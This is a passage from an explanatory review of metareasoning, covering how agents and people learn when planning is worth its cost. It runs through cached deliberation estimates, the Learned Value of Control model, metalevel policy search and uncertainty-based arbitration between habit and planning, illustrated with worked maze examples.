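| Original maze | 8.96 | 8.81 |
| Faster machine (planning costs 0.02) | 8.96 | 8.99 |
| Chest open in 10 of 100 episodes | 8.60 | 8.90 |

Bounded optimality therefore moves the choice from the agent to a designer or a training process.

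One objection is that finding the best program also takes a lot of work, so a designer has to decide how long to keep looking. Moving the choice to the designer still helps, because the designer searches once and the agent benefits in every episode. But the designer may run out of time before finding the best program, and a training process may end with a worse one. Even the best program is best only on average, and only for the environment in the formula. For example, "never plan" still fetches the key every time the chest is open, when the key isn't needed.

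Suppose an agent has learned in the original maze that planning is worth −0.15. This is a cached deliberation estimate, a stored, learned prediction of the value of computation in a kind of situation. Then the chest starts to be open in 10 of every 100 episodes, and planning becomes worth 0.30, but the agent still doesn't plan. It is taking the option that seems best to it, which is all Lipman requires, and it passes Mongin's test because its rule gives the same answer at every level. If it has had no sign of the change, Thorstad could still call its control of thinking rational. By Russell and Subramanian's standard it now has the wrong program, but only someone who knew how often the chest was open could tell. These arguments are good reasons to think that an agent can rationally act on such an estimate without further thought, but none shows that the estimate is accurate.

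## How can an agent learn when thinking pays?

An agent can learn a cached estimate of the value of deliberating in much the same way as it learns its other cached values. It notes some features of the situation, makes a plan, and works out how much better the planned action is than the one it would have taken without planning. It then subtracts a penalty for the time and computation planning took, and uses the result to adjust a stored prediction for situations with those features. Later, it looks up the prediction and plans only if it is positive. The lookup takes almost no computation, so the agent can use it without first deliberating about whether to do so, which avoids the regress.

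*Learning to select computations* credits Russell and Wefald with proposing in 1991 that learning to approximate the value of computation could make metareasoning practical. More than 25 years after that proposal, the paper reported only a few preliminary attempts in artificial intelligence and called the problem unsolved.

### One estimate for every episode

The simplest version stores a single number. Suppose the agent in the maze plans in every episode while it is learning, and keeps one estimate V of what planning is worth. After each plan it updates V:

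V ← V + α [ (gain − 0.2) − V ]

The gain is the payoff of the planned action minus the payoff of the action the agent would have taken from its cached values. It is 0 when the chest is locked. Write G for the gain when the chest is open. If the learning rate α is small, V settles near the average over both kinds of episode:

V ≈ 0.99 × (−0.2) + 0.01 × (G − 0.2) = 0.01G − 0.2

In the small-loss version, where G is 5, V settles at the −0.15 calculated earlier and the agent stops planning. In the large-loss versions, where G is 30, V settles at 0.10 and the agent keeps planning. Planning breaks even when G is 20. An agent that relies only on V will therefore skip planning when G is 19, even though it then loses 19 every time the chest is open. The break-even point rises as open chests become rarer. If the chest were open in one episode out of 1,000, G would have to exceed 200 for V to be positive.

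The estimate of −0.15 is the correct average, but planning isn't worth −0.15 in any episode. More experience won't help, because the agent averages every new result into the same number. The agent needs a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of episode.

Bad luck can leave an agent with a mistaken estimate, meaning one that differs from the true average for the situations it covers. There is a 37% chance that 100 episodes in a row will contain no open chest, in which case V is close to −0.2. This does no harm in the small-loss version, where the agent shouldn't plan anyway, but in the large-loss versions V has the wrong sign. More experience would correct the error, provided the agent kept planning.

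A high learning rate also causes mistakes. With α at 0.5, as in the earlier example of learning to fetch the key, a single open chest in the small-loss version raises V from −0.2 to 2.3, and V stays positive until the agent has met four more locked chests.

### Letting the estimate depend on the situation

Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that people learn estimates that depend on features of the situation. Their subject is cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response for the sake of a goal. Calculating how much control is worth takes time, and an impulse may turn into an action before the calculation is finished. They therefore suggest that the brain learns to predict the value of control and compares the stored predictions when it has to act. They call this the Learned Value of Control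 model. Its central equation is a weighted sum:

LVOC(s, c) = w₀ + Σ wₖ fₖ(s) + Σ wₗ cₗ + Σ Σ wₖₗ fₖ(s) cₗ − cost(c) − w_T T

Here s is the situation, and each fₖ(s) is a feature of it, such as the colour of a word. The control signal c sets the kind and strength of control, and T is the response time. The person learns the weights w. The terms w₀ and wₖfₖ(s) are the same whatever the person does, so they help to predict the reward but cannot affect the choice. The weights wₗ measure how useful control is in general, and the weights wₖₗ measure how much more or less useful it is when a particular feature is present.

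To apply this to the maze, let c be 1 for planning and 0 for not planning, and drop the assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the lid without a plan. Suppose there are scratches on the floor in 80% of the episodes with an open chest and 5% of those with a locked one. Scratches then raise the probability of an open chest from 1% to about 14%. In the small-loss version, the learned value of planning is roughly

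0.01 + 0.69 × (1 if there are scratches, otherwise 0) − 0.2

which is 0.50 with scratches and −0.19 without. The agent now plans in about six episodes out of 100 and catches four out of five open chests. So a feature can be quite unreliable and still make a coarse estimate much more useful.

The model keeps a probability distribution over the weights, not just one value for each, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every experience:

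P(w | e₁, …, eₜ) ∝ P(w | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁) × P(eₜ | w)

An experience e consists of the situation, the control signal, the reward, the response time and the next situation. The rule multiplies the old probability of a set of weights by how well those weights would have predicted the latest experience. In simple tasks, this amounts to fitting a straight line whose margin of error shrinks as data accumulate. If some of the reward is still to come, the model substitutes its own prediction of that part, as Q-learning does. It learns what tends to follow from more control and from less, and compares the two predictions, so unlike the single-number learner above, it doesn't need information about what would have happened without control.

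To choose a control signal, the model draws two sets of weights at random from the distribution, averages them, and picks the signal with the highest predicted value under that average. This leads it to try signals whose values are still uncertain. Suppose the estimated value of planning is −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of two draws is then positive, and the agent plans, in 24% of episodes. Once the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.05, this happens about once in 90,000 episodes.

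Lieder and colleagues don't insist on these details. They say the brain could learn the same predictions with a simpler mechanism that strengthens connections after reward.

### Five experiments on attention and interference

They tested the model by simulating five experiments by other researchers. In a visual search experiment by Lin, Lu and He, people had to find a T among three L's, each inside a circle of a different colour that appeared before the letters. During training the T was always in the green circle, and people found it faster and faster. When the T became equally likely to be in any circle, people were slower if it wasn't in the green one, and they gradually lost the habit of looking there first. The model learns to use a location's colour to predict the value of looking there, and it reproduced all three effects.

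Two of the experiments used the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Krebs and colleagues paid people for correct answers to two of the four ink colours, and people were faster and more accurate on those colours even though paid and unpaid trials were mixed together. In the simulation, payment cut response times on mismatched words from 691 to 541 milliseconds and errors from 11.8% to 4.9%. Bugg and colleagues offered no payment, but showed some words mostly in a mismatched ink and others mostly in their own colour. People handled mismatches better on the words that were usually mismatched. The simulated times were 655 milliseconds for those words and 722 for the others. People did not learn any better when the font gave the same information as the word. The model predicts this because a second cue does not improve a prediction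 that is already good.

In the flanker task, people name the colour of a central square between two others that may differ from it. Braem and colleagues rewarded correct answers on a random quarter of trials. Rewarding an easy trial, where all the squares matched, made people faster on the next easy trial than rewarding a hard one did. In the model, this happens because people learn to use less control after using less has been rewarded. However, the model predicts a difference of only 7 milliseconds, while people showed a difference of 27.

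The last experiment tested whether learning transferred to new pictures. People named animals in pictures that had an animal's name printed on top. They learned to use more control for species whose printed name was usually wrong, and continued to do so for pictures they had never seen. In the simulation, when the name on a new picture of those species was wrong, the model was faster (685 milliseconds against 709) and made fewer errors (3.2% against 4.8%). When the name was right and the extra control was unnecessary, the model was 3 milliseconds slower. People's estimates must have depended on a feature that the new pictures shared with the old ones, because they could not have stored a value for a picture they had never seen.

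Lieder and colleagues compared their model with two simpler ones. One strengthens the association between a stimulus and a control signal whenever reward follows. The other, win-stay lose-shift, repeats whatever worked last time and otherwise switches. The comparison gives numbers for three of the experiments, and lower numbers are better in each row.

| Experiment | Measure | Learned Value of Control | Associative learning | Win-stay lose-shift |
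|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | BIC | 1817.8 | 9763.2 | 3449.9 |
| Stroop with payment | BIC | 45.3 | 1333.9 | 2454.8 |
| Flanker | Mean squared error | 1.35 | 3.33 | 19.4 |

The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The visual search result is the most impressive, because Lieder and colleagues fitted none of their model's parameters to those data. In the other four experiments they did fit parameters, and the values varied a lot. For example, the satisfaction of giving a correct answer is worth 1.6 cents in one Stroop experiment and 18 cents in the animal experiment. The rival models could only switch interference control fully on or off, which may partly explain their poor fit.

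The significance tests in the paper are less informative than they look. The test for the payment experiment has 959,998 degrees of freedom because it counts simulated trials, not people. It shows that the model produces the effect, while the evidence that people do comes from the original experiments. The five experiments are good evidence that people learn from features of a situation how much control to use, but none of them involved choosing between a cached value and a plan. Extending the result to planning assumes that the two kinds of choice are similar. Lieder and colleagues cite other work in which the same kind of learning captures some of how people learn to plan.

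### When familiar features mislead

Because the model adds up the contributions of separate features, it predicts errors when the value of control is not the sum of those contributions. Bustamante and colleagues tested this with a modified Stroop task. People first learned that some ink colours meant naming the ink would earn a reward, while others meant they should read the word. They then learned the same kind of rule for certain words. In the final phase, naming the ink earned a reward if only the colour or only the word had been a cue for naming it. If both had, reading the word earned the reward instead.

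If each cue adds 1 to the predicted value of naming the ink, both together add 2, so the prediction is highest when naming the ink is the wrong thing to do. People often named the ink when both cues were present. Naming the ink takes more control than reading the word, so they were working harder for less reward. Lieder and colleagues call this a failure of self-control, and give the example of someone who has learned to word emails on a delicate topic very carefully. When such an email arrives five minutes before a talk, they start composing the perfect reply instead of thinking about how to open the talk.

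These people's estimate was mistaken rather than coarse. They could see both cues and had plenty of experience with each, but had not learned about the combination. The feature-based learning that let people handle new pictures of familiar animals led to the wrong estimate here.

### Searching between two bounds

The Learned Value of Control model leaves open which features an agent should record. *Learning to select computations* proposes a few that make sense for any problem, and a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search for learning how to weigh them. The method starts from the fact that the benefit of thinking lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower bound is the myopic value of information, which is the benefit that the one-step rule weighs against the cost of a computation. The upper bound is the value of perfect information. This holds as long as more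 thinking never makes decisions worse on average. The method then approximates the value of computation by a mixture:

VOC ≈ w₁ · VOI₁ + w₂ · VPI + w₃ · VPI_sub − w₄ · cost

VOI₁ is the myopic value, and VPI is the value of perfect information. VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation bears on. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which keeps the estimated benefit between the bounds. The weight w₄ is at least 1, and a higher value accounts for later computations.

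This can correct the earlier two-step planner, which stopped before laying out the possible routes. In the large-loss versions, that first step has a myopic value of 0 and costs 0.1, while perfect information is worth 0.30. The one-step rule sets w₁ and w₄ to 1 and gives −0.1. Setting w₂ to 1 and w₄ to 2 instead gives 0.30 − 0.2 = 0.10, which is correct. The same weights also give the correct value in the small-loss version, 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15.

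To find good weights, the method tries one set, runs the agent for perhaps 1,000 episodes, and records the average reward after subtracting the penalty for thinking. It then uses the results so far to pick the next set. Since the weights on the benefits must add up to 1, the method has only three free numbers to find, and ten rounds were usually enough.

In one test, the agent had to choose between two predictions, such as whether a share price would rise or fall, and each computation gave it a noisy hint. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible rule, and on average 20.3% above the one-step rule. The researchers also checked which weights best matched the exact value of computation. When the penalty for each hint was 0.1, the best match was the one-step rule. When it was 0.001, the best match put most of the weight on perfect information and multiplied the penalty by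 4.5, because the agent would normally go on to take more hints.

In choices among two to five options, the method scored 0.6535, which is 99.1% of the best possible score. The one-step rule scored 0.60, and an agent that always thought for as long as it could scored only 0.20. Hay and colleagues' longer-sighted rule, which takes into account further computations about a single action, did slightly better than the method, at 0.6559. A standard deep reinforcement learning network trained for more than 200,000 episodes scored 0.58, worse than the one-step rule. On planning problems small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy, the method reached 98.4% of that policy's score. On larger problems, finding the best policy would have taken more than six hours, so they could compare the method only with other approximations, and it beat all of them.

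The researchers also tested whether the method improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes. In their example, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city carries a penalty of 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard carries a penalty of 20. A supercomputer simulates one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. Even if it had taken 3.6 seconds, the manager would have lost at most one simulation. Her decisions were better with the rule than if she had divided the simulations evenly. These results leave out the time spent learning the weights, a reasonable omission if she will use them many times.

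The agent stores the weights here, rather than a value for each kind of situation. It calculates their inputs afresh from its current beliefs, as it also does under Keramati's rule for choosing between habits and planning. This lets the same weights work in different versions of the maze, but they can't make up for a false belief. If the agent is certain that the chest is always locked, it calculates that perfect information is worth 0, and no choice of weights will make it plan. The paper itself names two other limits. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly takes exponentially longer as the agent's model of the world grows, and the method assumes that the agent knows exactly how its own computations work.

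### Networks that learn when to think

A neural network can learn when to think without being given these quantities. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) built an early example in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*. It must get a spaceship to its mothership in exactly 11 time steps by firing the thrusters once, while the gravity of up to five planets bends the ship's path. One part of the system proposes how to fire, and a model predicts where the ship will end up. A manager then chooses whether to fire or simulate another attempt, and which model to use for the simulation. The manager is a model-free learner trained to minimise the ship's error plus a penalty for each simulation.

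With five planets, a network that fired without simulating had an average error of 0.583. Repeated simulation with a perfect model reduced this to 0.0683, and even a crude learned model reduced it to 0.375. With one or two planets, running more than two or three simulations hardly helped, but with four or five planets the network needed at least five to eight. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the penalty for simulating, the manager ran fewer simulations, and the number it chose stayed close to the best fixed number for that penalty.

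In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) go further and train a network to learn which mental actions to take. The network is recurrent, meaning that its internal state carries information from one step to the next. At each step it takes either a physical action, such as choosing a snack, or a mental action, such as considering how good one of the snacks is. A mental action leaves the world unchanged but incurs a small penalty. It sends a query to a separate module, which returns information for the network to use at the next step. Training rewards the network for good choices and subtracts the penalties for mental actions.

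In the snack task, the network learned to consider the options it was least sure about and to stop considering the worst of three, as people do. Chen and colleagues could also read an ideal reasoner's beliefs about each snack almost perfectly from the network's internal state. In a harder task, people had 15 seconds to plan a route through a branching map of 11 places, and could see the reward at a place only while looking at it. Both people and the network concentrated on places near the start and preferred to follow routes that had been good so far. People also often looked back to the previous place on a route, but the network did so no more often than chance would predict.

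These similarities are partly due to the set-up. Chen and colleagues let the network query a place only after it had queried the one leading to it, so it had to search forwards. They also chose the amount of randomness in its behaviour partly to match the human and animal data. In a third planning task, the network simulated the next state in the sequence 97% of the time, but early in training it had received an extra penalty for simulating anything off the path. Training was also long, at 15 million episodes for the map task.

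Chen and colleagues mention the worry that a separate controller of thought leads to an infinite regress, or to a little person inside the head whose own decisions need explaining. To avoid this, they use one network both to take in the results of thinking and to choose the next thought. This avoids the regress, but only because the computation used by the network's own steps isn't counted. Each step uses a fixed amount, and the network doesn't decide whether to take it.

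Like the actor in the earlier key-collecting agent, this network chooses by learned tendencies rather than by comparing stored values of computation. Those tendencies can still be out of date. Chen and colleagues froze the network's connections after training, and its internal state started afresh in each episode, so if thinking became more useful than it had been in training, the network could not carry what it learned about the change from one episode to the next.

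### Do people plan more when it pays?

To find out whether people weigh the benefits of planning, researchers need a task in which planning has benefits. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planners earn no more than model-free learners in the two-step task with spaceships and aliens, and described five factors that reduce the advantage of planning. The paper also introduced a version where planning does help. Each trial begins in one of two starting states, and both offer choices that lead to the same two places. A planner who finds treasure from one start can immediately use that knowledge from the other, while a model-free learner has to learn the values for each start separately.

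In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) varied the stakes from trial to trial in two tasks, one where planning was more accurate than cached values and one where it was not. They used people's choices to estimate how much people relied on planning at low and high stakes. People planned more in the task where planning was more accurate, and only in that task did higher stakes increase their planning.

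This pattern is what we would expect if people multiply the advantage of planning by the stakes and then subtract a fixed penalty for planning. Suppose planning adds 0.1 to the reward at low stakes and the penalty is 0.2. Planning is then worth −0.1 at low stakes and 0.3 when the stakes are five times higher. If planning adds nothing to the reward, it is worth −0.2 at any stakes. The pattern is hard to explain if people simply try harder when more is at stake, because they would then have planned more in both tasks.

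The experiments do not show how people form these values. A single stored average for the whole task could not produce a difference between high-stakes and low-stakes trials. People might store the advantage of planning and multiply it by the stakes they see, or they might learn a separate estimate for each level of stakes, as the Learned Value of Control model would if stakes were one of its features. Either way, they must have picked up the difference in accuracy between the two tasks from their knowledge of the task or from practice.

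Higher stakes do not improve every kind of control. Algermissen and den Ouden, in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, studied people's tendency to act when they might win something and to hold back when they might be punished, even when the opposite response is correct. In a preregistered experiment with 55 people, higher stakes slowed responses but did not reduce the bias. People may have spent the extra time on thinking that didn't help against this bias, or they may have only hesitated.

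The people in the stakes experiments also had an advantage over the agent in the maze, because they could see how much was at stake before they chose. In the hidden large-loss version, the agent can't tell an open chest holding 39 from a locked one until it plans, so it has no stake to multiply and can only rely on the average.

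## Can the agent's own uncertainty tell it when to plan?

An agent that learns cached values can also track how wrong each one might be. It has more reason to trust the stored value of 9 after fetching the key 500 times than after fetching it five times. This uncertainty can help it decide whether to use a cached value or plan afresh, even if it has never learned how useful planning tends to be.

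Reading this uncertainty avoids the regress because it takes almost no computation, as with looking up a learned estimate of the value of planning. The agent updates its uncertainty after every action as part of ordinary learning, so the current value is already available when it needs to choose.

### Trusting the more certain system

In Daw and colleagues' model, each system has a probability distribution over each action's value. The distribution is narrow if the evidence determines the value precisely and wide if it doesn't. The arbitrator uses the estimate from the system whose distribution has the smaller variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

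The planner's estimates are usually more certain at first, but the cache's estimates become about as certain with practice. For an action several steps from the reward, the cache's estimate can even become more certain than the planner's, because noise in the planner's search builds up with each step. Neither system's estimates become completely certain, since both systems gradually give less weight to old observations in case the world has changed.

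This accounts for a pattern in experiments where rats press a lever and then enter a food magazine to eat. If experimenters spoil the food, rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, and rats do this less once the food is spoiled, even after extensive training, though Daw and colleagues call the evidence for this less persuasive. Rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods also stay sensitive to the spoiling. In the model, this happens because their experience is spread over more actions, which leaves the cache less certain about each. The simulations reproduced all four results, but Daw and colleagues aimed to match the pattern, not the exact rates.

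An agent could also average the two systems' values, giving more weight to the more certain system. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* presents a 2026 navigation agent that does this and estimates each system's reliability from its prediction errors.

This comparison requires the planner to run every time. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, object that this doesn't fit what happens in rats' brains. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells in its hippocampus that normally signal its position fire as if it were running down one branch and then the other. These sweeps disappear with practice. If they are a form of planning, then a well-trained rat has stopped planning altogether.

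The comparison can also make an agent reject a correct plan. Suppose someone has emptied the chest and the planner's information is up to date. The planner computes a value of −1 for fetching the key, with a variance of 0.5, while the cache still holds 9, with a variance of 0.1. The arbitrator picks 9, which has the lower variance. In the model, overtrained rats keep pressing the lever for the same reason. The planner assigns the food a low value, but the cached value still determines what the rat does.

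### Planning when it could change the choice

Even a large uncertainty may not matter if one action is clearly better than the rest. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, therefore ask how much the agent would gain by knowing an action's value exactly. Their cached system, which they call the habitual system, stores a mean and a variance for each action. Write μ₁ for the highest stored mean and μ₂ for the second highest. If the true value of an action turned out to be q, the agent would gain

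- q − μ₁, if this was not the best-looking action and q is above μ₁;
- μ₂ − q, if this was the best-looking action and q is below μ₂;
- nothing otherwise, because it would make the same choice.

The agent doesn't know q, but its stored distribution gives the probability of each possible q. The average gain over that distribution is the value of perfect information (VPI) about the action. This calculation doesn't use the planner. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the agent can find the VPI with a formula instead of going through the possible values one by one.

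The agent then compares this benefit with the reward it could have earned in the time planning takes. It plans for action a only if

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

where R̄ is its average reward per unit of time and τ is the planning time. If the benefit is too small, it uses the stored mean for that action. It makes this decision separately for each action, so it may plan for one and use a cached value for another.

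The right-hand side arises because planning delays all later reward. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per second on average and discounts the future by 5% per second. Its expected future reward is then worth about 0.5/0.05 = 10. Planning for 0.1 seconds delays all of that reward and lowers its value by about 0.5%, which is 0.05. Multiplying the reward rate by the planning time gives the same answer, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

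The agent also uses two stored estimates to calculate how much reward it would give up by taking time to plan. It keeps a running average of its rewards, and in the simulations it predicts τ from how long its earlier plans took. The most demanding calculations update the stored distributions, but Keramati and colleagues point out that the agent does these after it has acted, so they don't delay the choice. The rule doesn't count the computation used for these updates, although Keramati and colleagues mention that one could add a term for energy.

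### A choice between 10 and 9

Suppose the agent knows that its best action is worth 10. A rival action has a stored mean of 9, so the gap d is 1. If the rival's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) is σ, the value of knowing the rival exactly is

VPI = σ φ(d/σ) − d Φ(−d/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. With a standard deviation of 1, this gives 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083.

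| Standard deviation of the rival | Value of knowing it exactly | Cost of planning | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.05 | Plans |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | 0.05 | Uses the cached values |

The stored means are the same in both rows. In the first, the rival has a 16% chance of being the better action. In the second, the rival would have to be five standard deviations above its mean to be the better action, which has a probability of about three in ten million. The agent switches from one policy to the other at a standard deviation of about 0.85.

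### How well the rule fits rats and people

Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 or 240 training trials. They then lowered the value of the food from 1 to −1 in the planner's model and left the cached values unchanged. After 40 trials, the value of perfect information still exceeded the reward the agent gave up by taking time to plan. The agent was therefore planning, and it pressed the lever less as soon as the food lost its value. After 240 trials, it had long since stopped planning, so it kept pressing.

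The overtrained agent eventually recovered. No food arrived during the test, so its average reward fell and it gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The cached values of its two actions also moved closer together, which made perfect information more valuable. Once the benefit of planning exceeded the reward given up, the agent started planning again and changed its behaviour. It recovered because it kept missing rewards that it expected, not because its planner's model already contained the new value of the food.

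The rule also explains why rats that choose between two levers for equally good foods stay sensitive to changes in the food. The two distributions continue to overlap, so knowing which action is better remains useful. The rule predicts that extensive training would lead the rats to stop planning if one food were clearly better. Daw and colleagues' model predicts that they would keep planning, because it doesn't account for the gap between the actions. As of 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this difference.

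Human response times provide some evidence. When people learn in advance which response goes with which signal, they respond more slowly if there are more possible responses, but this difference disappears with practice. The model reproduces both effects because it assumes that people plan at first and later use cached values. However, it predicts that response time rises linearly with the number of options, whereas in people it rises with the logarithm of that number.

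*Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* tests a related model with people, who rated items and their certainty about each rating before choosing between pairs. In the model, these first impressions determine how much effort a person puts into a choice before they think any further. People put more effort into choices between items they had rated similarly. They changed their minds in about 14.5% of choices, and did so less often when the ratings were further apart or when they were more certain of their ratings. This supports the idea that people use both the difference between ratings and their uncertainty to decide how much to think. It is only indirect evidence about planning, because the experiment didn't test whether people worked out the consequences of a series of actions.

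The gap and the uncertainty probably don't explain everything. The researchers mention, without showing the data, that people spent more time and effort choosing between two items they disliked than between two they liked.

### Changes that leave the signal the same

Suppose the true value of the rival with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 rises to 20, and the agent hasn't tried it since. Planning would now gain the agent 10, about 200 times the gain needed to justify planning. But the stored distribution hasn't changed, so the value of perfect information is still 0.00000001 and the agent doesn't plan. The agent makes an unchecked error, which means it acts on a wrong cached value because nothing has prompted it to plan.

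The agent would discover its error if it tried the rival action. Keramati and colleagues' agent sometimes chooses actions with lower values, so it may correct the error. The uncertainty signal doesn't help it do so, because that signal depends only on what the cached system has experienced.

Keramati and colleagues assume that true values drift, so the stored uncertainty can grow with time. Suppose the rival's variance grows by 0.0001 with every step since the agent last tried it. The agent wouldn't plan until the variance had risen from 0.04 to about 0.72, which would take roughly 6,800 steps. It would take just as long if the rival were still worth 9, so this growth makes the agent check old values from time to time but doesn't identify which ones have changed.

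Telling the agent about the change doesn't affect the signal either. Keramati and colleagues state that instructions can change the planner's model without altering the cached values or the value of perfect information. In the example, the model could already contain the new value of 20, and the signal would still give no reason to run the planner. They add that, at least in some cases, people who are told about a change do seem to override a habit, which their model doesn't explain.

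They also propose an experiment to test whether the planner's uncertainty affects the arbitrator. A rat learns to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, but training stops while it is still planning. The experimenters then put it directly into that arm a few times, with the food missing or arriving at random. This makes the planner less certain about the food but gives the cached system no new experience of the fork. Finally, the rat starts from the opposite end of the maze. If the planner's uncertainty has no effect on the arbitrator, the rat should still head for the same place. If it makes the same turn as before and ends up in the other arm, it has switched to a habit, and Keramati and colleagues' model is wrong. In Daw and colleagues' model, making the planner less certain can cause such a switch.

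### Uncertainty about an average

The maze shows another way a confident agent can fail to plan when it should. Daw and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from risk. If an agent knows that an action brings a reward exactly half the time, it faces risk but has no uncertainty about the action's value.

In the hidden large-loss version, going straight to the chest yields 39 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the others, an average of 0.39. An agent that had tried this 100 times would typically know the average to within about 0.4. The key yields 9, so the gap is more than 20 times this uncertainty. Perfect information about the average is therefore worth practically nothing, so under the rule the agent doesn't plan. But planning would show whether the chest is open in the current episode, which is worth 0.30 per episode, more than the 0.2 that planning subtracts.

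The agent could instead store the whole distribution of payoffs for going straight. There is a 1% chance of getting 39, which is 30 more than the key brings, so the same calculation would give the correct 0.30. This works only if planning can reveal the payoff in advance. Suppose the chest were always closed at first and a random device opened it in 1% of episodes, after the agent had committed to going straight or getting the key. The payoffs would have the same distribution, but planning would gain nothing and the agent would lose 0.2 each time it planned. The agent therefore also needs to know how much of the variation its planner can predict, and the distribution doesn't contain that information.

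All this also assumes that the agent measures its uncertainty correctly. A neural network, for example, can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

### Planners with imperfect information

The rule weighs the time planning takes against the value of *perfect* information, so it assumes that the planner will find the exact value. Keramati and colleagues call this a strong assumption. At the start of a new task, both systems may be untrained. The cached system's uncertainty then makes planning seem very valuable, but the planner can't yet give a useful estimate, and the agent would do better to explore. Keramati and colleagues think this phase is short, because the planner learns quickly and an animal can often see how a new place is laid out before exploring it.

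A planner can be fairly good and still not be worth using. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, suppose planning removes only half the variance. The expected gain falls from 0.083 to about 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for planning. An agent following the rule still plans, because the rule uses 0.083 as the expected gain.

The simulated planner searches at most three steps ahead and uses the cached system's values for everything after that. If one of those later values is wrong, the agent can plan and still get the wrong answer.

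Because the rule considers one action at a time, the agent can also plan too little. Suppose the two actions have means of 10 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. Knowing either value exactly is worth about 0.04, less than the 0.05 it costs, so the agent doesn't plan for either. But knowing both is worth about 0.117 and costs 0.10, so planning for both would be worthwhile. The one-step rule stopped too early because it was short-sighted in the same way.

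*Trading mental effort for confidence* models mental effort without assuming perfect information. One parameter sets how much a unit of effort reduces uncertainty, and another sets how far that effort tends to move the estimates. The agent predicts the size of the change but not which option it will favour. The paper estimates these parameters from people's behaviour. An agent would need its own way to get them, and if it learned them from the results of its earlier thinking, they would be part of a cached deliberation estimate. Uncertainty would then supplement a learned estimate of how useful thinking is, not replace it.

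### Simpler signals

Pezzulo and colleagues use a simpler calculation than the value of perfect information. They divide the variance of an action's cached value by the gap between that value and the alternative's value, adding 0.0001 to the gap to avoid dividing by zero. Their agent simulates the action if the result is above a fixed threshold of 0.5. In the choice between 10 and 9, the result is about 1 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.04 when it is 0.2, so the agent simulates in the first case but not in the second, as before.

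The ratio is less reliable when two values are very close. Suppose both actions have a cached value of 10, and one has a standard deviation of 0.01. The ratio is 1, so the agent runs a simulation, although it would gain only 0.004 on average from knowing the exact value. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the absolute values of the actions and uses a fixed threshold for the cost.

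Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide: Self-Control and Meta-Decision Making*, suggest quantities that don't depend on any particular action. They note that working out the exact costs and benefits of control raises a problem of infinite regress, and offer this approximation as a shortcut:

Net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Control here includes planning instead of following a habit. Controllability is how much an agent's choices affect what it gets, and one measure of it is the difference between the reward for the best action and the reward for a random one. Average reward represents what the agent could otherwise earn in the same time. An agent can estimate both controllability and average reward from experience and use them in many situations.

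Average reward is a good measure of what an agent loses by planning if it would otherwise spend the time getting reward at that average rate. It overstates the loss if the agent has nothing else to do. Someone waiting for a lift loses nothing by planning dinner, however high their average reward. Boureau and colleagues point out that the measure also leaves out later benefits, such as those of training a struggling employee. They add that it treats a resource as either fully in use or free, so it doesn't apply directly when a task takes up only part of working memory. Keramati and colleagues note that a running average doesn't respond immediately when an animal becomes hungry, although food, and therefore time, should now be worth more to it.

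Controllability can be misleading because it compares the best action with a random one, while the agent needs to compare the planned action with the one it would take anyway. If the chest is always locked, fetching the key yields 9 and going straight yields 0. A random choice yields 4.5 on average, so controllability is 4.5. But the agent would already fetch the key based on its cached values, so planning adds nothing.

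Controllability even ranks the versions of the maze in the wrong order. When calculated from the average payoff of each action, it is about 4.4 in the small-loss version, where planning isn't worthwhile, and about 4.3 in the two large-loss versions, where it is. Boureau and colleagues call these quantities rough proxies and suggest that an agent could refine them with more specific information, such as its uncertainty about a particular action.

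An agent may also wrongly apply what it learned about controllability in one situation to another. In experiments on learned helplessness, animals first receive electric shocks they can't escape, and some later accept shocks they could escape. Boureau and colleagues suggest that experience of having no control lowers the estimated benefit of control in other tasks. These animals' estimates may have been accurate in the situation where they learned them, but they are wrong in the new one.

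## Can surprise tell the agent when to plan again?

An agent's stored uncertainty reflects its past experience, so it can't reflect a change the agent hasn't met yet. But once the agent acts, it can compare what happens with what it predicted. Surprise, the mismatch between the two, takes little computation to measure, and the agent can use it as a trigger by planning again when it passes a threshold.

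### What an agent can be surprised by

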